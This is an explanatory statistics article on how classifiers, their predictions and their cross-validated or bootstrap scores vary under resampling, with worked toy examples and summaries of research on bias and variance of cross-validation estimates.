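# How much a classifier and its scores change when the training data are resampled

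## What changes when a classifier is refitted on resampled data?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as patients who will die within thirty days and patients who will survive. Analysts fit the rule to a sample of past cases with known outcomes. Another sample from the same population would have produced a somewhat different rule, with different predictions and a different measured performance. Few analysts can afford to collect many new samples to measure these differences, so they refit the classifier on parts of the sample they have, or on random re-draws from it, and record what changes. This is called resampling, and its two main forms are cross-validation and the bootstrap.

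### From predicted risk to score

An event is a case with the outcome of interest, a non-event is a case without it, and the event rate is the share of events among all cases. Most classifiers output a risk between 0 and 1 for each case and flag the cases whose risk reaches a threshold. The fitting procedure is every step that turns data into a classifier, including filling in missing values (imputation), selecting variables, tuning settings and estimating the coefficients, which are the weights of the variables in the final formula.

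A loss measures how bad a prediction is. A crude loss is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right. Another common loss codes an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, then squares the difference between that code and the predicted risk. The average loss over many cases is a score.

A classifier's score on its training data is too good because the fitting procedure adapts to accidental patterns in those cases that new cases don't share. Fox and Monette (2026), in *Cross-validating model selection*, simulated an extreme example with a numerical outcome. They generated 1,000 cases whose outcome was pure noise with a variance of 1, so no model could have an expected squared error below 1 on new cases. A stepwise search through 100 irrelevant variables still selected 15 of them and reached a training error of 0.93. Statisticians call this gap between training error and expected error on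 new cases optimism. Scoring a classifier fairly requires test data, meaning cases that were not used in the fitting.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 test cases one of three risks, and 10 of the cases are events.

| Predicted risk | Events | Non-events | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

With a threshold of 0.20, the classifier flags the 30 cases in the top two rows. Sensitivity, the share of events that are flagged, is 8/10 = 0.80. Specificity, the share of non-events that are not flagged, is 68/90 = 0.76. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are events. It is low, at 8/30 = 0.27, because non-events outnumber events 9 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces 22 false alarms. A threshold of 0.50 would raise positive predictive value to 0.50 and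 specificity to 0.94, but reduce sensitivity to 0.50.

The AUC (area under the curve, called the c-statistic in many medical papers) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counted as half. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The event has the higher risk in 629 of them and the same risk in 212, so the AUC is (629 + 212/2)/900 = 0.82. An uninformative ranking would have an AUC of 0.5.

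The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving every risk leaves it unchanged. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, also depends on their size. The ten events contribute 5 × 0.50² + 3 × 0.80² + 2 × 0.95² = 4.975, the non-events contribute 2.1 by the same arithmetic, and dividing the total by 100 gives 0.071. Lower scores are better, and the benchmark is the score for giving everyone the event rate of 0.10, which is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

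### Ways of resampling

K-fold cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing. The analyst randomly divides the cases into K equal parts, called folds, fits the classifier to K − 1 of them and scores it on the remaining one. After K rounds, with a different fold held out each time, each case has one prediction from a model fitted without it. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write e_i for the loss of case i under that model, and the cross-validated estimate is the average (e_1 + … + e_n)/n. This average combines the losses of K different models, and none of them is the final model fitted to all n cases, so saying which error it estimates takes some care.

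The common variants of K-fold cross-validation change how the data are divided into folds. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K = n, so each fold is a single case and the analyst fits n models. Repeated K-fold cross-validation runs the procedure several times, reshuffling the data each time, and averages the results. Stratified K-fold cross-validation gives each fold nearly the same number of events, which matters when events are few. If 12 cases, 3 of them events, are divided at random into three equal folds, at least one fold has no events 71% of the time, and sensitivity and the AUC are undefined in that fold.

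In repeated random splitting, or Monte Carlo cross-validation, the analyst draws a random test set of, say, a fifth of the cases, fits the classifier on the rest, and repeats the process with a new draw each time. Unlike in cross-validation with folds, the number of times each case is tested varies by chance. After ten such splits, about 11% of the cases have never been in a test set, while others have been in four or five.

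An analyst forms a bootstrap sample by drawing n cases with replacement from the n cases in the original data, so some cases enter it several times and others not at all. Each draw misses a given case with probability 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368 as n grows. The expected share of the original cases that enter the sample is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 64.8% for n = 12 and 63.4% for n = 100, and approaches 63.2%. The remaining cases, about 37%, are called out-of-bag cases and can serve as test data for the model fitted to that bootstrap sample.

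O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, describe all these schemes in one notation. A case influences the score through its own loss when it is in the test set, and through the models it helps to fit when it is in a training set. They accordingly split the variance of the score into sampling variance, which comes from which cases were drawn from the population, and split noise, which comes from how those cases were divided into training and test sets. Repeating the procedure with new splits can average out split noise but does not reduce sampling variance, because it adds no new cases. For scores that average a loss over cases, O'Connell and Speiser prove that K-fold cross-validation, unlike random splitting and the bootstrap, avoids split noise to a first approximation because it gives every case equal weight in both roles.

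### Twelve patients in three folds

An example with twelve invented patients is enough to show what changes when a classifier is refitted. Each patient's record contains two yes-or-no signs, fever and cough. The event to predict is hospital admission, which happens to three of the patients.

| Fold | Event | Non-events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fever only | fever only; cough only; neither |
| 2 | fever and cough | fever only; cough only; neither |
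| 3 | cough only | fever only; neither; neither |

For each sign, the fitting procedure takes the event rate among patients with the sign minus the rate among patients without it, and keeps the sign with the larger difference. It then predicts that a patient's risk is the event rate among training patients with the same value of that sign. The threshold is 0.3.

With fold 1 set aside, eight patients remain. Two of the three patients with a cough had the event, and none of the five without a cough did, so the event rates differ by 0.67. For fever, the rates are one in three and one in five, a difference of 0.13. The procedure therefore keeps cough and predicts 0.67 for patients who have one and 0 for the rest. The other rounds work the same way.

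| Fold set aside | Sign kept | Risk with / without it | Risk for a new patient with cough, no fever | Brier score on that fold | Events flagged there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cough | 0.67 / 0 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | cough | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | fever | 0.50 / 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 of 1 |

Refitting a classifier on resampled data changes the fitted model, its prediction for a single case and its overall score. In one round the model uses a different sign, and in the two rounds where it uses cough, it assigns cough different risks. A new patient with a cough and no fever gets a predicted risk of 0.67, 0.50 or 0, depending on which four patients were left out of the training data, and two of the three models flag this patient. This variation in the prediction for one case is called prediction instability. The overall score is 0.14 on one fold and 0.36 on another.

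The cross-validated Brier score, averaged over all twelve patients, is 0.27. When the procedure is fitted to all twelve and scored on the same twelve, it gets 0.16, which looks better than the 0.19 for giving everyone the event rate of 0.25. Under cross-validation, the procedure does worse than that baseline. But the cross-validated score also varies with how the patients are shuffled into folds, and this variation is split noise. Exchanging only the events of folds 1 and 3 lowers the score from 0.27 to 0.23, with the same patients and the same procedure.

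Real data show the same levels, and one often changes without another. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, note that another sample of the same size can change a model's chosen predictors, their weights, the shape of their effects, and the interactions between them. The score can change even if none of these do. When Fox and Monette ran ten-fold cross-validation on a model of labour-force participation among 753 married women, the selection step kept the same five variables in every round, with broadly similar coefficients. The misclassification rate still ranged from 28% to 41% across the folds, which each held only about 75 women.

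The opposite pattern, a steady overall score with unstable individual predictions, is more worrying for anyone who acts on a single prediction. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, took 500 heart-attack patients, 35 of whom had died within thirty days, and refitted a logistic regression on bootstrap samples of them. (Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the variables into a risk.) Across the refits, 95% of the AUC values fell between 0.77 and 0.82, yet a patient to whom the original model gave a risk of 0.2 received anything from about 0 to 0.8. The AUC is an average over pairs of patients, so it can hide large changes in individual risks. Its range here is also too narrow to apply to new patients, because Riley and colleagues scored every refitted model on the same 500 people and the same 35 deaths.

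### Repeating the whole fitting procedure

In the toy example, each round chose its own sign. Suppose the analyst had instead chosen cough once, using all twelve patients, and repeated only the risk calculation. The cross-validated Brier score would have been 0.21 instead of 0.27, because the held-out patients would have helped choose the sign that was then tested on them.

When there are many variables, selecting them before cross-validation can make the error estimate useless. Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* simulate 200 people with 1,000 random gene measurements each and a cancer diagnosis decided by coin flip, so every classifier should be wrong about half the time. If the 20 most significant genes are selected from all the data and only the regression on those 20 is cross-validated, the estimated error is 3%. If the selection is done inside the folds, the estimate returns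 to nearly 50%. In their own noise data, Fox and Monette got a cross-validated squared error of 0.96 with selection outside the folds and 1.07 with selection inside. With the labour-force data, both methods gave 33%, as one would expect when the same variables are selected in every fold. However, the analyst can only learn that selecting outside the folds was harmless by also doing the selection inside them.

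Steps that never use the outcome can also bias the score if they are done before the data are split into folds. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, allows an analyst to select the variables with the highest variance before the split. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that this can bias the score in either direction, as can rescaling variables or merging rare categories. They found such preprocessing in 7 of 20 *Science* articles that had used cross-validation. How much the bias matters in practice remains open, as they acknowledge, but an analyst can easily avoid it by computing every transformation from the training part alone and applying it unchanged to the test part. The same rule holds for imputation and tuning.

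### Random seeds

Some fitting procedures give different classifiers from identical data because they involve randomness. A neural network starts from random weights and processes the cases in random order. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, draws cases and variables at random for each tree. The seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines these choices.

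Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, used simulated data to separate variation due to the training sample from variation due to the random seed. They refitted each model 100 times on 500 training cases and looked at people whose true risk lay between 0.4 and 0.5. For a two-layer neural network, the middle 95% of a person's predicted risks spanned 0.49 on average when each refit used a new training sample, and 0.14 when only the seed changed. For a logistic regression with a deterministic fitting algorithm, the spans were 0.26 and exactly 0. Miller and Blume describe the network's two sources of variation as comparable in size, which fits the results at 5,000 cases, where the spans were 0.15 and 0.09, better than those at 500.

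Scores also depend on the random seed. In five deep-learning tasks, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that bootstrapping the data moved the score most, while the starting weights generally accounted for less than half as much variance. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, retrained text classifiers with 100 seeds each and found far larger effects from the seed. For transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, the standard deviation of the F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value) exceeded 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases. Bootstrapping the test results gave standard deviations of about 0.015 or less. Part of the apparent conflict between the two studies arises because Yuan and Zobel's bootstrap re-drew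 only the test results of models already fitted, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues retrained on every re-draw.

O'Connell and Speiser exclude seeds from their variance formula by holding them fixed or averaging over them. An analyst who changes the seed with every refit measures the combined effect of data and seed, and needs a few refits on identical data with different seeds to separate the two.

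## Which error does a cross-validated score estimate?

None of the K models trained during cross-validation is the final model, so how good an estimate the cross-validated score is depends on which of three errors the analyst wants to know.

### Three candidate targets

D is the available data, D_k is the same data without fold k, and f_D is the classifier fitted to D. A new case from the same population has features X (the variables used for prediction) and an outcome Y.

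| Target | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the fitted model | Err(D) = E[loss(f_D(X), Y), given D] | Expected loss on new cases of the one model fitted to D |
| Average error of the procedure | Err_n = E[Err(D)] | Err(D) averaged over all possible samples of n cases |
| K-fold test error | [Err(D_1) + … + Err(D_K)]/K | Average error of the K models fitted in one run |

The procedure's average error is fixed for a given population and sample size, but the other two errors change from sample to sample.

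Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, chose to estimate the K-fold test error, which is the average test error of the K fitted models, because it is mathematically convenient. Each model is tested on cases that were not used to fit it, so the cross-validated score is an unbiased estimate of this error. If the fitting procedure is also stable, meaning that replacing one training case barely changes its losses, the score is approximately normally distributed around the K-fold test error in large samples. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) interprets such averages as the expected loss of a model picked at random from those fitted in the run, though few people would deploy a model chosen that way.

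The twelve invented patients show how far the targets can differ. Suppose that 30% of the population have a cough and 40% have a fever, independently of each other, and that the risk of admission is 0.4 with a cough and 0.1 without, regardless of fever. When fitted to all twelve patients, the procedure keeps cough and predicts a risk of 0.50 with it and 0.125 without it. That model's expected Brier score on new patients is 0.138. The three models fitted during cross-validation have expected scores of 0.163, 0.141 and 0.214, and the mean of these, 0.173, is the K-fold test error. The cross-validated score was 0.27, far from both, because it was computed from only twelve patients. Finding the procedure's average error would require many more samples of twelve.

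### Why the score can't track the fitted model's error in least squares

Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary least squares, the cross-validated score computed from D is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to D, once the features of the n cases are given. Ordinary least squares predicts a numerical outcome as a weighted sum of the features, with the weights chosen to minimise the squared errors on the training data. The theorem assumes that squared error is the loss, and that the true relationship is also a weighted sum, plus normally distributed noise with the same variance for every case.

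The fitted model's true error depends on the training data only through the model's coefficients, because the error equals the noise variance plus a term that measures how far the fitted coefficients are from the true ones.

Given the features and the division into folds, the cross-validated score depends only on the full model's residuals, which are the differences between the outcomes and that model's predictions. Adding any weighted sum of the features to every outcome leaves the score unchanged, because each of the K fits absorbs the change in its coefficients and each held-out prediction moves by exactly as much as the held-out outcome. The full model's predictions are themselves a weighted sum of the features, so subtracting them from the outcomes leaves only the residuals and does not change the score.

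With 100 cases and 20 features, the noise is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in 100 dimensions. Least squares fits the part of the noise that lies in 20 of those dimensions, which makes the coefficients wrong, and leaves the part in the other 80 as residuals. If the noise is normal with constant variance, these two parts are independent because they lie in perpendicular directions. The noise that determines how good the model is is therefore independent of the noise that determines its score.

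Bates and colleagues restate the result using a hypothetical second data set with the same features but freshly drawn outcomes. A cross-validated score from the second data set would be just as useful for judging the model fitted to the first as a cross-validated score from the first.

The score could therefore track the fitted model's error only through the features, because some sets of features allow more precise coefficients than others. This effect was small in a simulation by Bates and colleagues, who drew 100 cases with 20 independent, normally distributed features and ran ten-fold cross-validation. With a noise variance of 1, their formulas give the fitted model's error a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.09, and only about 1% of its variance comes from the features. The rest comes from noise in the outcomes, which the score gives no information about. Across the simulated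 data sets, the correlation between the score and the fitted model's error was below 0.01. The score's correlation with the K-fold test error was higher but still only 0.085.

The score therefore had a smaller mean squared error as an estimate of the procedure's average error than of the fitted model's error. When the number of cases, n, and the number of features grow in proportion, this gap shrinks no faster than 1/n. The variance of the score shrinks at the same rate, so the gap never becomes negligible relative to it. If the number of features stays fixed as the number of cases grows, the two errors converge so quickly that the distinction stops mattering. The distinction therefore matters when the sample is small or the model has many coefficients for the number of cases.

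### Classifiers and other estimates

The proof uses special properties of least squares, and no equally general theorem covers classifiers. The evidence for classifiers comes mostly from simulations, which show a weak but nonzero correlation. Bates and colleagues found a small correlation for logistic regression, larger than the one for least squares, but the score was still slightly closer to the average error of the procedure. They also tried ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and the correlation rose to as much as 0.15 with heavy shrinkage. They tentatively suggest that when a model adapts less to its training data, those data act more like new data when used for testing.

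Yousef (2019), in *A Leisurely Look at Versions and Variants of the Cross Validation Estimator*, found a higher correlation for the AUC, averaging 0.29 between the estimated and true values. He simulated two classes with five normally distributed features, trained a classifier on 1,000 training sets at each of ten sample sizes, and measured each classifier's true AUC on 2,000 new cases. Classifiers with almost the same true AUC often had estimates far apart, on opposite sides of the mean.

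Yousef's algebra also shows how strongly the estimates must correlate with the fitted models' true AUC to be closer to it than to the procedure's average AUC. Let s be the standard deviation of the fitted models' true AUC, t the standard deviation of the estimates, and r the correlation between the two. The estimate's mean squared error for the fitted model, minus its mean squared error for the procedure's average, equals s² − 2rst, so the estimate is closer to the fitted model when r exceeds s/(2t). In his simulations s/t averaged about 0.41, which puts the threshold near 0.21, below the correlation of 0.29. The cross-validated AUC was on average slightly closer to the fitted model's AUC than to the procedure's average, the reverse of the least-squares result, and Yousef concludes that the two targets are estimated about equally well. Cross-validation therefore can't be said always to estimate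 the average error better. As with least squares, though, the score does little to show whether a particular fitted model is better or worse than the procedure's average.

The mismatch can be worse for sensitivity and specificity. In *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, Huang (2026) studied classifiers fitted by choosing the coefficients and threshold that minimise a weighted count of training errors. In one set of simulations with three features and 400 cases in each class, ten-fold cross-validation estimates of the fitted classifier's overall weighted error were off by 0.010 on average, while the training error was off by 0.017. But cross-validation did worse than the training error for the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity), where they were off by 0.029 and 0.024, even though the training error was consistently too low and cross-validation had almost no bias.

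This happens because the K models have slightly different thresholds from the final one. Near the best threshold, a small shift hardly changes the overall weighted error, because a rise in one kind of mistake offsets a fall in the other. But the rate of each kind of mistake changes in proportion to the shift. The K models' average can therefore match the final model's overall error but not its false alarm rate. Huang's result applies to classifiers fitted by counting errors, whose thresholds converge unusually slowly as the sample grows. He reports similar patterns when logistic regression supplies the coefficients and only the threshold is chosen by counting errors, which is closer to common practice.

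Other resampling methods have the same difficulty. Bates and colleagues show that, in least squares, the standard bootstrap estimates of prediction error, including the one that tests models on out-of-bag cases, also depend only on the residuals, so the independence theorem applies to them too. It also applies to data splitting if the analyst trains on one part, tests on the other, and then refits the model to all the data before using it. Without the refit, the test cases give an unbiased estimate of the error of the model that the analyst will use, but that model is trained on fewer cases and its score is based on fewer test cases.

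### The bias from smaller training sets

The cross-validated score also refers to a smaller sample than the one behind the final model. In ten-fold cross-validation with 100 cases, each model learns from 90. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) restates the standard result: the expected score equals the average error of the procedure at the size of the training sets. For K equal folds,

E[cross-validated score] = Err_m, with m = n − n/K.

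The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a cross-validated score usually understates how well the final model performs, because the final model is trained on more data and more data usually make a model better. On average, a loss is too high and an AUC too low.

The formula Err_n = 1 + p/(n − p − 1), from Bates and colleagues, gives the exact size of the bias for least squares with p normally distributed features and a noise variance of 1. With 100 cases and 20 features, the final model has an average error of 1.253, and the expected score depends on the number of folds.

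| Folds | Training cases per model | Expected score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.690 | 0.437 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.339 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.290 | 0.037 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 99 | 1.256 | 0.003 |

Using more folds reduces the bias but requires fitting the model more times. Having more cases also reduces it, and with 1,000 cases and ten folds the bias falls to about 0.002. If the average error follows a curve a + b/n, as is typical of models with a fixed number of coefficients, the bias with K folds is b/(n(K − 1)), so going from five folds to ten cuts it by more than half.

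Error estimates for classifiers are also higher when the models are trained on fewer cases. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 100 cases, 20 features and logistic regression, models fitted to all the cases had an average misclassification rate of 28.7%. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains each model on 90 cases, gave an average estimate of 30.4%, and a single split with 80 training cases gave 33.3%. When the features were less predictive, all three figures lay between 39% and 40.1%, because the models had less to learn from the extra cases. Procedures that search for a few useful variables among many can be more sensitive to the number of training cases, since they may find the right variables with n cases and miss them with slightly fewer.

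The bias is often small compared with the random variation. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, fitted least-squares models with ten features to 1,000 simulated samples of 90 cases and scored them by mean absolute error. The fitted models had an average error of 0.851. Repeated splits with 80 training cases gave an average score of 0.859, close to the error of 0.861 for models trained on 80 cases. The excess over 0.851 was negligible relative to the spread of the scores from sample to sample. In the least-squares example with ten folds, too, the bias of 0.037 is less than half the standard deviation of the fitted model's error. Cross-validated scores are thus pessimistic on average, but any single score may still understate the error of its model.

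### Deploying one model or comparing procedures

A hospital about to deploy a model needs to know that model's error. Cai and colleagues describe the cross-validated score and this error each as an average plus a random deviation, where the two averages are similar and the two deviations are nearly independent. The score therefore forecasts the error much as the mean of one sample forecasts the mean of the next. The forecast is centred in roughly the right place, but an interval around it has to account for both deviations. Nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation inside each training set, can provide such intervals. For a direct estimate, *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) favours a separate evaluation set, which plays no part in fitting or choosing the model. A hospital with few cases may not be able to spare enough of them for this, and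 the forecast may be the best it can get.

A researcher comparing fitting procedures wants to know their average errors, which cross-validation estimates, though for slightly smaller training sets. Comparing two procedures is also easier than estimating the error of either one. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, simulated 1,600 cases with a numerical outcome and compared random forests with boosting, which builds a model from many small trees in sequence. The forests were noticeably more accurate on new data. Yet over 1,000 repetitions, the cross-validated errors of the two methods had almost the same distribution, so it was hard to tell from a single score which method had produced it. When the two scores were compared within each repetition, however, the forests consistently had the lower error.

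This happens because both scores contain the same large source of noise. Even the best possible prediction rule makes errors on these 1,600 cases, and in Wager's simulation the average of those squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.035 from sample to sample. This average enters both scores equally and cancels in the difference, which then depends mainly on how much worse each method is than the best possible rule. Wager proves that when two methods approach this rule at certain moderate rates and one is clearly better, the probability that cross-validation picks the better method approaches 1 as the sample grows.

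That guarantee helps little when two procedures are almost equally good. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) shows that a common way of computing a confidence interval from the difference between two cross-validated scores can fail, and warns against reading much into small differences.

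## Does the spread between folds measure the uncertainty of the score?

Ten-fold cross-validation produces ten scores, and many papers report their mean and standard deviation in the form 0.80 ± 0.05. Readers tend to take the 0.05 as the uncertainty of the 0.80. The uncertainty of the mean score is its standard error, the standard deviation it would have if the analyst drew many new samples of the same size and cross-validated each one.

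The standard deviation over folds differs from the uncertainty of the overall score because it describes single folds and depends on their size. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of cases and the sample has 1,000 cases. Error rates have a standard deviation of about 0.028 on folds of 200 cases and about 0.057 on folds of 50. Moving from five folds to twenty therefore doubles the standard deviation reported after the ± sign, although the overall score is no less certain. Some analysts divide the standard deviation by √K, which gives the standard error of a mean of K independent numbers, but fold scores are not independent.

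### Correlated folds

In ten-fold cross-validation, each model learns from nine folds, and any two models share eight training folds. The cases in each fold also help train the models tested on the other folds. Both facts can make the fold scores rise and fall together from sample to sample.

Let s² be the variance of one fold's score over repeated samples, and r the correlation between the scores of two folds. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, is then rs². The variance of the mean is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

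Var(score) = s²[1/K + (1 − 1/K)r].

The naive estimate of the variance of the mean score is the observed variance between the folds divided by K. The observed variance depends only on differences between fold scores, so anything that shifts all the scores together cancels out. If each fold score has variance s² and any two have correlation r, their squared difference averages 2s²(1 − r). The observed variance averages half of that, so the naive estimate averages s²(1 − r)/K. Subtracting this average from the true variance of the mean score leaves exactly rs², whatever the number of folds.

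With ten folds, s = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the true variance is 0.0025 × 0.19 = 0.000475, which gives a standard error of 0.022. The naive variance averages 0.0025 × 0.9/10 = 0.000225, less than half the true variance, and gives a standard error of 0.015. The undivided standard deviation over folds, which is also commonly reported, would be about 0.047, more than twice the true standard error.

A correlation of 0.1 matters this much because averaging reduces only the part of the variation that differs between folds. Averaging more folds with the same s and r would never bring the standard error below s√r = 0.016. The correlation can also be negative, and then the naive estimate is too large. It can't be lower than −1/(K − 1), or −0.11 for ten folds, because the variance of the mean would then be negative.

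### No unbiased estimate from one run

An analyst who knew r could correct the naive estimate. But Bengio and Grandvalet proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no correction based on the losses from one run is unbiased in every population.

The analysis starts from the loss on each case, e_1 to e_n. Before sampling, the cases are interchangeable, so three numbers describe all the variances and covariances of the losses.

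| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | Variance of one case's loss | Some cases are harder to predict than others, and some models are worse |
| ω | Covariance between two cases in the same fold | The same model predicts both, so a poor model raises both losses |
| γ | Covariance between two cases in different folds | The two models have training cases in common, and each case helps to train the model that predicts the other |

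With m = n/K cases per fold, every case has m − 1 others in its own fold and n − m in other folds. The variance of the score is therefore

Var(score) = [σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ]/n.

γ is the covariance between two fold scores, written rs² earlier. It is generally nonzero even with two folds, whose training sets don't overlap, because each fold's training set is the other's test set.

Bengio and Grandvalet first show that an unbiased estimate would have to be a weighted sum of products e_i × e_j. The expected value of such a product is the covariance of the two losses plus μ², where μ is the expected loss. If the products of a case with itself have a total weight of a, the pairs within folds b, and the pairs between folds c, the sum has the expected value

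a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²).

For this to equal the variance in every population, a must be 1/n, b must be (m − 1)/n and c must be (n − m)/n. The μ² terms must also cancel, which requires a + b + c = 0. But these weights add up to 1, so no choice of weights works. Subtracting an estimate of μ² doesn't help either, because the natural estimate, the square of the score, exceeds μ² on average by exactly the variance the analyst wants to estimate.

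The n losses can be rewritten as n − K independent comparisons between cases in the same fold, K − 1 comparisons between fold means, and one overall mean. The naive estimate uses the K − 1 comparisons between fold means. Estimating how much the overall mean varies would require several overall means from independent samples, but a single run gives only one. Assuming that the losses are normally distributed doesn't change this. Neither does shuffling the same cases into new folds, since the new losses are not an independent draw from the population. The theorem also covers leave-one-out cross-validation and the difference between two procedures' scores.

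The bias can be large. In principle γ can lie anywhere between −mσ²/(n − m) and σ², so no estimate has a small bias in every population. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation of least squares with 30 features. In small samples γ contributed a large part of the variance, but its contribution shrank as the sample grew, because the ten fits became nearly identical. When they made 5% of the cases outliers, with features and noise ten times as spread out as in the others, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 training cases per feature.

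The theorem applies to estimates that use only the losses from one run and assume nothing about the fitting procedure. Interval methods avoid it by assuming that the procedure is stable, by running it on more resamples, or by estimating a different quantity.

### The two roles of each case

The three-part formula shows that the covariances matter, but it doesn't show what determines their size. O'Connell and Speiser explain what does, using an identity that separates a case's influence as a test case from its influence as a training case.

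The validation influence of a case is the loss it would have on average over models trained on other samples, minus the average loss of all cases. Its training influence is the change in a fitted model's expected loss when this case is in the training set, multiplied by the number of training cases so that it doesn't vanish as samples grow. To a first approximation, the score equals its expected value plus the average validation influence plus the average training influence of the n cases. The cases are independent of each other, so

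Var(score) ≈ (V + T + 2C)/n,

where V is the variance of the validation influence, T is the variance of the training influence, and C is the covariance between the two influences of the same case. The full identity is exact at every sample size. It adds terms for the joint effects of two, three or more cases, which for many procedures shrink faster than 1/n.

A simple rule, a variant of one that O'Connell and Speiser use in their proofs, shows both roles. It ignores all features and gives everyone a risk halfway between the training event rate and 0.5. If 20% of the population are events, the predicted risk is about 0.35. An event then has a Brier loss of 0.65² = 0.42 and a non-event has one of 0.35² = 0.12, so replacing a non-event in the sample with an event raises the sum of the losses by 0.30 through testing. The replacement also raises the predicted risk, which was already too high,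 and this adds another 0.15 through training. In samples of 400 cases, the number of events has a standard deviation of 8, so the score has a standard error of 8 × 0.45/400 = 0.009. A formula that treats the fitted model as fixed includes only V and gives 8 × 0.30/400 = 0.006.

The fixed-model formula can also overstate the standard error. If the rule predicts halfway between the training event rate and 0, the predicted risk is about 0.10, which is too low, so an additional event in the training data improves it. Testing then contributes 0.80 and training −0.10. The true standard error is 0.014, and the formula gives 0.016.

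If the rule predicted the training event rate, the training influence would vanish in large samples. The prediction would be close to the value that minimises the expected loss, and a small shift near a minimum hardly changes that loss. The same holds for any model scored with the smooth loss that its fitting minimises, such as logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed outcome). If the analyst reports the Brier score of the same model instead, T and C generally remain, unless the model's form is correct or the fit also minimises the Brier score.

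O'Connell and Speiser checked the identity by simulation. They used samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 cases with two features, and a smoother, which predicts a weighted average of the outcomes of nearby training cases. For each combination of sample size, score and resampling scheme, they measured the variance over 100,000 data sets. The measured variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the predicted variance when the prediction included the joint effects of pairs. The first-order formula alone was off by as much as 23%.

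For the Brier score, V was 0.0137, T was 0.0025 and C was 0.0043, so the fixed-model formula left out 45% of the first-order variance. For the squared error of a numerical outcome, C was negative and the training terms lowered the total from 7.8 to 5.1, so the fixed-model formula overstated the variance by half.

The same constants determine the correlation between folds. With ten folds, they imply a correlation of about 0.09 for the Brier score, close to the 0.1 in the worked example, and about −0.04 for the squared error. The naive standard error from the spread between folds would be 28% too small for the Brier score and 27% too large for the squared error. These figures come from one smoother on artificial data, so the values will differ for other procedures. But no single correction factor can work in general, because even the direction of the error depends on the procedure and the loss.

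All these variances describe how far the score falls from the procedure's average error for training sets of the size used. An analyst who wants to estimate just the K-fold test error can treat the K fitted models as fixed and needs only V.

### Repeating cross-validation

Since one run leaves the uncertainty unknown, it is tempting to run cross-validation many times with new shuffles and look at how much the results vary. But this variation is only split noise. For a given data set, the results of R shuffles are independent, so averaging them divides the split noise by R, and O'Connell and Speiser show that for R repetitions of K-fold cross-validation

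Var(score) = sampling variance + (split noise of one run)/R

holds exactly. Their simulations with the Brier score and 250 cases show how the two parts compare.

| Scheme | Models fitted | Standard error of the score | Share of variance due to split noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 250 | 0.0100 | 0% |
| Ten folds | 10 | 0.0101 | 1% |
| Five folds | 5 | 0.0102 | 2% |
| Two folds | 2 | 0.0109 | 15% |
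| Ten random splits, 10% of cases tested | 10 | 0.0123 | 33% |

Suppose an analyst repeats ten-fold cross-validation 100 times in this setting. The 100 results have a standard deviation of about 0.001, a tenth of the true standard error. If the analyst divides this by √100 to get the standard error of the mean, the reported value is 0.0001, too small by a factor of 100. More repetitions make the reported value even smaller, while the true standard error stays at 0.01.

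The ten random splits require as many fits as ten folds but give a 49% higher variance, because the number of times each case is tested varies at random, so repeating them is worthwhile. With K folds, a new shuffle changes only which cases share a fold, which matters little for a procedure whose predictions depend on many training cases at once.

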